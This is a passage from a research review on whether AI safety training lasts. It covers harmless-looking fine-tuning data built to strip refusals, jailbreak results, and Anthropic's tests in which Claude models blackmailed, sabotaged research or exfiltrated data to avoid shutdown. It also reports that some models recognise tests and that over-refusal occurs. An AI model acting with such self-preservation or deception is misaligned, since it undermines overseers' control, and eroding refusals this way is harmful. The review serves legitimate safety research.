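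The theorem depends on a particular assumption about how the data is distributed, which the paper acknowledges as its main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, so it does not account for the order of training. Most importantly for the choice between suppression and reframing, its result depends only on the amount of data, whatever the content. If the theory is right, the effect of training on carefully reasoned replies should wear off as easily as the effect of training on an equally large set of stock refusals.

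Ji and colleagues use "rebound" in their own sense, to mean that the more deeply a model has learned good behaviour, the faster it reverts when trained the opposite way. To test this, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They also ran a version with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, before levelling off. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

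This pattern doesn't obviously follow from the theorem, which implies that alignment from a larger dataset should change less under further training. It is also hard to reconcile with PEARL, which suppressed both faults most thoroughly on GPT-OSS-20B and had the smallest rebound. The finding that unrelated training reduced emergent misalignment fits the theory better. The insecure code was a small addition to much more training, so elasticity would predict that its effects wear off too.

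*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) develops the theory by attributing the most damage to new examples whose target answers differ sharply from what the safety-trained model would have written. On this account, a dataset with no harmful content could still undo safety training if it contained many such examples.

### Harmless examples that teach a model not to refuse

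Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built data of this kind in *Safety Offset Learning*. They altered ordinary, harmless instructions so that a safety-trained model tended to refuse them, then trained the model to give the original helpful answers. The examples contain nothing harmful, but each one teaches the model to answer where it would have refused.

In a preliminary test, researchers inserted alarming keywords into the instructions. When four keywords were scattered through each instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 91% of the altered requests. After training on the helpful answers, it failed to refuse 69% of the harmful requests in a standard test set. When the same four keywords came in a block at the end, the model initially refused 94% of the altered requests, but after training it failed to refuse only 5% of the harmful ones. The researchers' explanation is that a model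 can learn to ignore a block of words in a predictable place without changing how it refuses in general, but can't do the same with scattered keywords. A single scattered keyword also had little effect, since it rarely caused a refusal before training.

For the main experiment, the team rewrote each instruction in full to make refusal more likely. An automated check for harmful content flagged none of the resulting examples. After training, each model answered the same test set. The table shows how harmful the answers were, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

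| Model | Ordinary harmless data | Rewritten harmless data | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The size of the effect depended on how often the model had to abandon a refusal. With the same 100 source instructions and answers, training on rewrites that the model initially refused 6% of the time led to a harm score of 1.07, compared with 2.03 for rewrites it refused 88% of the time. The model's refusal rate on 200 ordinary instructions hardly changed, so the training had not just stopped it from refusing anything.

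Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data did little damage in this experiment, but Bach's team found that fine-tuning on the Dolly dataset raised the share of direct requests that got harmful answers to about a quarter. The two experiments used different instructions and different measures of harm, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Neither experiment shows that harmless fine-tuning is generally safe or dangerous.

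Wang and Hu's team tested only standard safety-trained models, so their results are not evidence that a model trained to reframe would have retained its safe behaviour better after further training. It might have, because a model that answers the legitimate part of a sensitive request has less of a refusal habit for later training to overturn.

### Safe behaviour that later training hides

Further training may also hide safe behaviour without removing it. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models that developers had trained to reason at length. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers 33% of the time, and a Qwen model with 7 billion gave them 45% of the time. Adding a few demonstrations of safe behaviour to the prompt lowered these rates to 17% and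 23%, though both models then did worse at mathematics.

The researchers suspected that reasoning was interfering with refusal. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives, once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples. They then removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. Harmful answers became clearly less common, while removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

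A method called SafeReAct trains a small add-on so that the full model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of the pruned model when the prompt also contains a safety reminder. Harmful answers fell to 0% for the Llama model and 1% for the Qwen model, and each lost only one percentage point on a mathematics test. SafeReAct also cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a financial one.

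The evidence only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the original safety mechanisms survived. The reminder may have added new safety, which the add-on then made permanent. The researchers also chose their pruning settings by how well the pruned models did on JailbreakBench, although the two models did about as well on a second test set. In addition, the researchers note that models like these two didn't start from safety-trained versions, so it's unclear how much safety they had to begin with. OpenThinker-7B is a better example because its developers built it from a safety-trained Qwen model. SafeReAct reduced its harmful answers from 43% to 0%, but the pruning experiment didn't include OpenThinker-7B.

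If the conclusion holds, an unwanted behaviour can lie dormant after safety training, and refusal can likewise lie dormant after later training that seems to have erased it.

### Good behaviour can fade too

The clearest example of positively taught behaviour wearing off is in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026). They tested two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had taught to approach situations through a philosophy of impermanence. Claude Opus wrote the training examples, which included reasoning that applied this philosophy to many kinds of prompt. One version was trained on these examples alone, while the other first went through midtraining, an extra stage of training on synthetic documents.

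The philosophy was meant to make the model less self-interested. De la Fuente and Conmy measured this with simulated scenarios in which a model could commit murder or transfer data without authorisation (exfiltration), and averaged the two rates. Ordinary Qwen3-32B misbehaved in roughly 40% to 46% of runs, compared with about 10% for the version trained only on the examples.

The researchers then trained both versions on the model's own answers to harmless, generic prompts. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Both versions' scores on difficult science questions improved during this training, so a developer who monitored only ability would have missed the loss. The result comes from one training run per version, and the researchers treat the exact figures with caution.

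These examples contained reasons and a complete alternative way of responding, yet later training on harmless data undid most of their effect in one version. Giving reasons is therefore not enough to make a behaviour last. He's SFT-treated cheating model had a recovered fraction of only 0.08 after unrelated training, but the models, behaviours and later training all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoned examples are less durable than other kinds.

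The timing of harmless data may matter as much as its content. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 of the model's own answers to generic prompts into the training from the start, the final model misbehaved 4.0% of the time. A model that received this kind of data only after learning the philosophy misbehaved 41.0% of the time, about as often as ordinary Qwen3-32B. The two models came from separate series of experiments, but the gap is large enough that the order of training probably accounts for much of it. Later training eroded the behaviour more when it continued with the same small add-on than when it started a new one or updated the whole model.

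### Whether anything overshoots

None of these experiments establishes overshoot. In He's experiment, every treated model finished below the 26.52% misalignment that an ordinary GPT-OSS-20B reached after the same retraining. The closest, at 25.68%, was the model trained to recognise its own writing. That treatment gave almost no lasting protection, but it didn't increase misalignment. The stricter control, an untreated misaligned model, would start at 29.5%, so it would have to become less misaligned while training on more insecure code for any treated model to finish above it.

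Ji and colleagues come closest to claiming overshoot. They report that models with more safe training performed worse after unsafe training than models with less, which closely resembles the white bear effect. But every model in the comparison had at least 1,000 safe examples, so the results don't show what the unsafe data would have done on its own. The models also learned from examples of good replies, with no penalty on bad ones. Even if a run without safe examples confirmed the overshoot, it would therefore count against teaching good behaviour at least as much as against suppressing bad behaviour.

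## Refusing outright versus redirecting the answer

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. It had trained earlier models to answer a request in full if they judged it acceptable and to decline otherwise. It trained GPT-5 to write safe completions, which give as much help as OpenAI's policy allows. OpenAI also compared this training with refusal training in two otherwise similar models.

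### Two wordings of one request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of refusal training with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, answered the first with specific components and refused the second in one sentence. The details would be equally dangerous either way, but o3's decision depended on what the wording suggested about the user.

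Requests like this are dual-use: they could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A model that can only comply or refuse will either fail a professional planning a display or risk helping a bomb-maker hurt people. GPT-5 declined to give any figures for the first request. It referred the user to fire safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft questions for suppliers.

### How safe-completion training works

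The training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illegal activity, that has its own written policy. The researchers add this policy to the request, and a reasoning model consults it before choosing one of three response modes. The model can answer directly if the request is harmless. If the policy restricts the subject without banning it, the model can give general guidance without operational detail. If no part of the request is safe to fulfil, the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

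A judge model then discards unsafe answers. The new model learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request, without seeing the policy. In one example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds hidden in a bag. The reasoning identifies this as a request for help with theft, and the answer declines, explains that theft is illegal and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

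The larger change is in the reinforcement learning that follows. Graders give each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

An answer can get a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by giving clear reasons for declining and offering useful alternatives. Serious policy violations get an $s$ of 0, and borderline ones get an intermediate score. The table applies the formula to four possible answers to one risky request, using made-up scores.

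| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Redirected answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Unsafe answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A grader that checked only whether the model had declined would give the same score to a bare refusal and a redirected answer that also declines, so training would not reward the model for adding anything useful. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them would give the unsafe answer 1.0, close to the 1.2 for the bare refusal. Multiplying them prevents helpfulness from making up for a serious violation.

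But the borderline answer also earns more than the bare refusal. If a method such as GRPO compared these four answers, their average reward would be about 0.34, so training would make the borderline answer more likely and the bare refusal less likely. The bare refusal would earn more only if the borderline answer's safety score fell below about 0.22. The method's safety therefore depends on how harshly the grader scores answers that are only slightly unsafe.

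OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, changing the test from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For instance, a model can now describe broadly how car thieves operate but can't give detailed instructions. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should decline to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

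### A matched pair of models

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models resembling OpenAI's o4-mini. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, about two-thirds of which concerned illegal activity. A reasoning model classified the apparent intent behind each prompt and marked each answer safe or unsafe. It rated safe answers for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and unsafe answers for the severity of the harm.

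The table shows how the safe-completion model compared with the refusal model.

| Apparent intent | Safety | Severity of unsafe answers | Helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Less moderate harm, more low or negligible harm | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Less moderate harm, more low or negligible harm | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Less high-severity harm, more low-severity harm | More than 1 point higher |

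The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain a point or more by adding a few sentences to a refusal. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3. The improvement in safety on dual-use prompts is better evidence for the method, because a choice between complying and refusing works worst on these prompts. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although the researchers think the extra failures were probably less serious.

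On 620 prompts related to biological weapons and other biological risks, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model's answers were about half a point more helpful.

The automatic safety grader applied OpenAI's own policy, which could favour a model trained to reason about that policy. To check for this bias, the researchers had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing the policy. Three to five people judged each pair. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's answer more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also had a third lower share of answers rated clearly unsafe.

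This is good evidence that redirecting can produce better answers than refusing without making a model less safe. However, the reward also penalises unsafe answers, so this doesn't test reframing without penalties. Some of the improvement may also come from the rewritten policy.

### From o3 to GPT-5

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, is less controlled. GPT-5 had safe-completion training, but the models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 85% for o3. On the prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

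OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more mixed results for the version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning. In conversations with several turns, it handled requests about illegal activity significantly better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions. But it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI judged the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity.

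The same document includes a test with known jailbreaks, which better measures whether safe behaviour generalises to unusual prompts. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, GPT-5 without extended reasoning avoided unsafe output 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o. With reasoning, it did so 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for o3. Safe-completion training may make a model better at handling ambiguous requests without making it much harder to jailbreak.

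### Training a model on its own redirected answers

OpenAI's method requires detailed policies, trained graders and a lot of reinforcement learning. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, in which open models improve their own answers and then learn from them. The model first rewrites a sensitive request, keeping any plausible legitimate need and removing the harmful part. It then rewrites its original answer to meet that need. A judge model keeps the new answer only if it is more helpful than the old one. Finally, SFT trains the model to give the new answer to the original request without the intermediate steps.

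The guidelines for rewriting requests come from moral philosophy, mainly John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits restrictions on people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Under this principle, the mere possibility that a user has bad motives is not enough reason to withhold information. When only the user is at risk, the priority under the guidelines is to inform the user's decision rather than prevent it. A developer might reasonably want a stricter rule for users at risk of suicide.

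Five of the seven models gave significantly more helpful answers after this training. On held-out prompts, the new answers from Llama 3.1 8B were more helpful than its old ones 89.7% of the time and less helpful 9.1%. Training on redirected answers from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, worked slightly less well, with 83.4% of answers more helpful and 16.3% less helpful. Neither source of answers gave consistent gains for the two Mistral models.

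The judge that scored these comparisons had also selected the training examples, so the models might have learned to produce answers that this particular judge rates highly. Two other judges agreed with it on helpfulness 74% to 92% of the time.

Manoranjan and colleagues also compared SHARD with DPO on general human preferences and with training models to reason about safety before answering. SHARD's answers were significantly more helpful than the DPO model's in six of seven cases and the reasoning model's in four of seven. The reasoning models often gave bare refusals. The researchers think this is because the models reasoned about whether to answer but little about how.

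However, the DPO training made one pass over 6,000 general examples, while SHARD made three passes over examples from the same datasets as the test prompts. The experiment also didn't include a model trained to refuse those prompts, which would have allowed the most direct comparison between refusing and redirecting.

Rewriting the example answer seems to matter more for helpfulness than rewriting the request with a new interpretation. On one of two test sets, Qwen3.5-9B's answers beat its original ones 48.5% of the time with the full method and 49.7% without the step that rewrites the request. On the other set, removing that step reduced the win rate from 65.3% to 53.4%. Without the step that rewrites the answer, the original answers won 74.9% of the time on the first set.

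Redirection also helped most when the request was most harmful. In tests where models followed the rewriting steps without any training, their new answers to the most harmful requests won 63.4% of comparisons and lost 21.4%. For harmless requests, wins and losses were almost equal. OpenAI's matched pair showed a similar pattern, probably also because any useful content is better than a bare refusal.

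A model can misjudge what the user needs. When asked how to go about "terminating" disliked people, Phi-4 declined and then explained how to dismiss employees. The explanation was harmless but might not have been what the user meant. The trained models simply refused, as they had before training, when a request had no plausible legitimate purpose, such as one for a named nurse's home address.

The training seems to have preserved most of the models' safety. The five models with reported results refused 81.5% to 95.5% of 200 prompts that called for refusal, and a separate classifier labeled nearly all their other answers safe. After training, the two Qwen models complied with at most 1% of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, but Mistral 7B complied with 38.8%. Manoranjan's team attributes the high rate to weaknesses the Mistral models already had.

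### Whether to keep the refusal

A developer who trains a model to redirect still has to decide whether the answer should begin with a refusal. The evidence is mixed. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both. With safety datasets of 256 to 2,048 examples, models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests than the other two groups.

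The result suggests that adding a reason to a stock refusal isn't enough to prevent needless refusals, perhaps because the stock sentence still gives the model a shortcut.

But an opening refusal can also help keep the rest of an answer safe. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tested this through activation steering, without any training. They constructed one direction from the difference between a model's activations on harmful requests that it refused and on those that it answered. They constructed a second direction from the difference between explained refusals and short ones, then removed any overlap with the first. When a request makes the model's activations resemble the refusal direction, the method adds both directions as the model writes:

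$$h'_i = h_i + a\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{i}{T}}\right)v_{\text{ref}} + b\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{i}{T}}\right)v_{\text{alt}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's activation at token $i$, $T$ is the maximum length of the answer, $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the refusal direction, and $v_{\text{alt}}$ is the direction towards explanations and alternatives. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the initial strengths of the two directions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $a$ was 1.5, $b$ was 1.0 and $T$ was 512. By token 128, the refusal direction's strength has therefore fallen from 1.5 to 0.75, and the alternative direction's has risen from 1.0 to 1.5. The answer tends to start with a refusal and move on to something more useful.

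The table shows results for Llama on four sets of harmful requests. Kwon's team counted both safer suggestions and explanations of why a request was harmful as alternatives.

| Steering | Answers with an alternative | Of those, answers with harmful information | Answers with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Refusal direction only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Alternative direction only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
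| Both | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

Steering in both directions nearly tripled the share of answers with a safe alternative, but it also raised the share of all answers that combined an alternative with harmful information from about 2% to about 13%. These figures exclude harmful answers with no alternative, so they don't show how much the total number of harmful answers changed. Steering without the refusal direction produced harmful information even more often, which supports keeping a refusal at the start. Steering changed little for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already gave safe alternatives 84.3% of the time.

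In OpenAI's safe-completion training, a grader penalises any harmful detail in the alternative, whereas Kwon and colleagues steer a model towards offering alternatives without checking what they contain. Encouraging a model to say more after refusing gives it more opportunities to reveal something harmful, so redirection needs its own safeguard.

### Refusals and rebuttals in later turns

Well before safe completions were introduced, the 2024 study *Rethinking harmless refusals when fine-tuning foundation models* found that rebuttals inserted into a conversation prevented later misconduct better than polite refusals did. Four GPT models played roles in car sales, housing and share trading, and rebuttals eliminated the unwanted behaviour in three of the four models.

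The study also found that a model's stated reasoning did not always match its actions. In the housing scenario, one model reasoned that it could not discriminate by race, then discriminated in its final answer. After rebuttals, the models wrote out their reasoning almost every time, and such contradictions nearly disappeared.

The result could also matter for training, because a model that learned to write rebuttals would add each one to the conversation, where it might influence the model's later answers in the same way. To test this, researchers would need to train comparable models on each kind of reply and then continue the conversations.

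### Replacing a robot's bad habit

Robotics offers a more direct comparison between suppressing a behaviour and replacing it. In *REDIRECT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers on 100 good demonstrations of a task and 30 that contained a brief mistake. One robot arm, for instance, learned to place one cup inside another but often knocked it over when letting go. The researchers then tried to correct these habits using about 1% of the computation needed for full training.

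The study compared three methods for training a robot's controller. Suppression made the mistaken actions less likely around the time of the mistake, without specifying what to do instead. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the controller more practice on good demonstrations. REDIRECT, the replacement method, found a good demonstration that matched the robot's situation just before the mistake and trained the controller to continue as the demonstration did. Suppression and REDIRECT also included practice on good demonstrations to protect the rest of the task.

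The simulation column gives average success rates on three tasks that involved moving cubes. The last column gives the number of successes in 20 attempts at placing the cup with a real arm.

| Controller | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 68.2% | 5 |
| Suppression | 70.2% | 6 |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | 73.7% | 9 |
| REDIRECT | 90.3% | 18 |
| Trained only on good demonstrations | 93.1% | 20 |

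Suppression did change the robot's behaviour, but often for the worse. In a further experiment with three kinds of mistake in the same task, suppression fixed 53.2% of the cases that had failed but spoiled 30.1% of those that had succeeded, so overall success rose only from 63.3% to 64.0%. REDIRECT fixed 70.0% of the failures and spoiled 12.7% of the successes, raising the success rate to 81.0%.

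The advantage came from teaching the right action at the point where the robot went wrong. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the controller on the matching good demonstrations in their original context, success in simulation was only 77.8%. Replacement alone, without practice on good demonstrations to protect the rest of the task, reduced success to 39.0%, well below the starting point.

This comparison is stronger than most in language modelling because suppression and REDIRECT corrected the same moments in the same demonstrations and, in simulation, used the same amount of computation. But the methods were judged by whether the robot completed its task, which favours a method that teaches it what to do. A robot that avoids one bad way of releasing a cup still has to release it, whereas a language model can safely decline a dangerous request. The result is therefore more relevant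 to faults such as cheating on exam questions, where the model should still produce a correct answer, than to requests it should refuse.

### The missing test of durability

None of these studies trained its models further to see whether the old behaviour would return. OpenAI and Manoranjan's team tested the quality and safety of answers, and the rebuttal study tested later turns in a conversation. Zhang's team measured how well robots performed immediately after correction. ALTSTEER leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its effect disappears when the steering stops.

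Training a model to give better answers does not necessarily make its safe behavior more durable. He et al. found that misalignment returned about as much after SFT on thoughtful, helpful replies as after gradient ascent. A model trained to redirect may have less of a refusal habit to lose, but it has also been trained to discuss dangerous subjects in general terms, and further training might more easily teach it to add the missing details.

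OpenAI's matched pair would suit a reactivation test because the two models had the same amount of safety training and similar safety scores on malicious prompts. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same harmless data, then on the same harmful examples, and measure how quickly each began to give unsafe answers. They would also need to measure severity, since the model that gave unsafe answers less often might give more dangerous ones.

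## Training on reasons instead of avoidance alone

A developer can also teach a model why an unwanted behaviour is wrong. The most detailed public account of this approach comes from Anthropic, which used it to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in tests.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas and found that some took seriously harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment, because the models were working as agents that could use tools on their own. In the best-known test, a model handling a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

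Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety examples for the Claude 4 models were ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story might. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

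### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov's team first tried training on scenarios very similar to the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of honeypots, situations in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected the model's own answers, used a judge model to discard those in which it chose the unethical option, and trained the model on about 10,000 of the rest with supervised fine-tuning. The misalignment rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

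The researchers then collected new answers to the honeypots with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned to give such answers without it. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. Under this instruction, the model could argue openly against an unjust rule but should leave the final decision to people. Training on these answers cut misalignment to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

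Both sets of examples show good conduct. In a sample written without the extra instruction, an agent that diagnoses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system, partly because it would compromise its own integrity. In a sample written with the instruction, an agent considers falsifying performance data, lists its ethical obligations and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. The 15% and 3% results therefore compare training on less ethical reasoning with training on more, and training penalized neither model for misbehaving.

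Even so, the first dataset may have worked much like suppression. If a model trains on its own answers after a filter has removed the bad ones, its average first update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\ \mathrm{good})}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla \log P_\pi(\mathrm{good} \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\nabla$ is the change to the weights that most increases the quantity after it. The left side is the average SFT update from the answers that pass the filter, and the right side is the update that raises the total probability of a good answer. So at the start of training, the filtered examples teach the model only to give bad answers less often. Any reasons in them are reasons the model would have given anyway. The equation holds exactly only for the first update, and only if the model in training wrote the answers.

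Training on answers written under the extra instruction can teach the model everything the instruction changed, including its reasons, its openness about doubt and its deference to people. The drop from 15% to 3% could come from any of these changes. The weak result from filtering alone isn't unusual. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing undesirable examples from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly, and blackmail is one of the behaviours it examines.

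### Advice on someone else's dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues got their most efficient result from examples that look much less like the tests. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, because people who know the grid should make that decision. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout and suggests allowing quick automatic responses only when they are easy to reverse.

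The researchers based the dataset on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They produced each example in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections that separate prompts could address.
2. Claude invented a fairly high-stakes situation in which a user needs help.
3. Claude drafted the user's message and a system prompt.
4. Claude reviewed this draft and rewrote it, partly to make the user sound more like a real person.
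5. Claude answered the message under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrote the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

The table shows the average misalignment rate on the three tests after training on each dataset.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misalignment |
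|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, good conduct only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Difficult advice, without step 4 | not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice, without step 6 | not given | 19% |

The advice data matched the larger honeypot dataset with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it generalised better. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either size of honeypot dataset.

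Training on advice did almost nothing without the final rewrite, even though the first drafts already followed an instruction to respect the constitution. The rewrite therefore matters, but this result doesn't show which of its changes made the difference. The rewritten answers may give better reasons, but they may also be more accurate, more practical or more deferential to human oversight. Kutasov's team describe them as higher in quality and don't separate these possibilities.

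Anthropic has used methods like these in its released models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time in the original test, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. The two kinds of data don't seem equally good at producing broader improvements, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on honeypots like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on such honeypots.

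A low blackmail rate can also reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In an experiment on Sonnet 4.5 described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers switched off internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model then threatened blackmail some of the time. Training on thousands of honeypots might make a model better at recognising them, although this experiment didn't test where Sonnet 4.5's suspicion came from. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found concerning behaviour by AI agents in new simulated deployments, despite the progress on the original tests.

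### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

Reasons can also appear in documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues wrote synthetic documents that discuss the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They trained a base model on these documents, then turned it into an assistant with a small set of ordinary chats. They suggest this might help because the documents change the model's predictions about what an AI is like before it learns to act as one.

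They added fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. A story can narrate a character's reasoning as well as its actions, and many of these showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation. None was written to resemble the blackmail test. Adding about 12,000 stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the other documents alone. Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than Sonnet 4's because this model had little safety training, so the two models' figures aren't comparable.

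The researchers aren't sure what made the stories work. They suspect examples of good psychological health helped, but acknowledge that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have done the same. They found that documents taught the facts of the constitution better than chats with the same information. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had done more than memorise it. But the trained models described Claude's beliefs and their own somewhat differently, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

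To see whether the gains would last, Kutasov's team prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One received ordinary SFT, and the other three were trained on constitutional documents and then given different kinds of SFT. The team then trained all four with reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would survive training on something else.

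### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a similar method on open models. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the models on synthetic documents about a model spec (a document that sets out how a model should behave) and the reasons for it. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary examples of good behaviour.

In the first experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. The first copy then preferred cheaper art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The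 explanations changed what the models learned from the conversations, since models trained on the documents alone showed these values less.

For the main experiment, the researchers wrote a spec on self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers trained the models first on documents about the spec, then on short conversations that reflected it. The tests were quite different from these conversations. In them, an email agent learned that it might be replaced and could leak company data or put an employee in danger.

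| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misalignment | Qwen3-32B misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The conversations in the middle row also contained reasons, in a written chain of thought before each answer. That row follows the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. Both models were therefore taught reasons, but in different ways, and the more successful one also trained on an extra 41 million tokens of documents. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations, Qwen3-32B without the documents eventually caught up, with both versions close to zero. But it needed about ten times as many conversations with reasoning to match the midtrained version. The documents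 therefore seem to greatly reduce the number of example conversations needed, but they may offer little advantage once a developer has enough of them.

De la Fuente and Conmy found that later harmless training erodes this improvement. They also compared the released Qwen3-32B models without that later training. In the same murder and data-transfer scenarios, misbehaviour averaged 4.3% with midtraining and 12.3% without it, which broadly supports the original result. But all of the improvement came from data transfer, which fell from 20.0% to zero, while the murder rate rose from 4.7% to 8.7%.

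### When aligned and misaligned documents have similar effects

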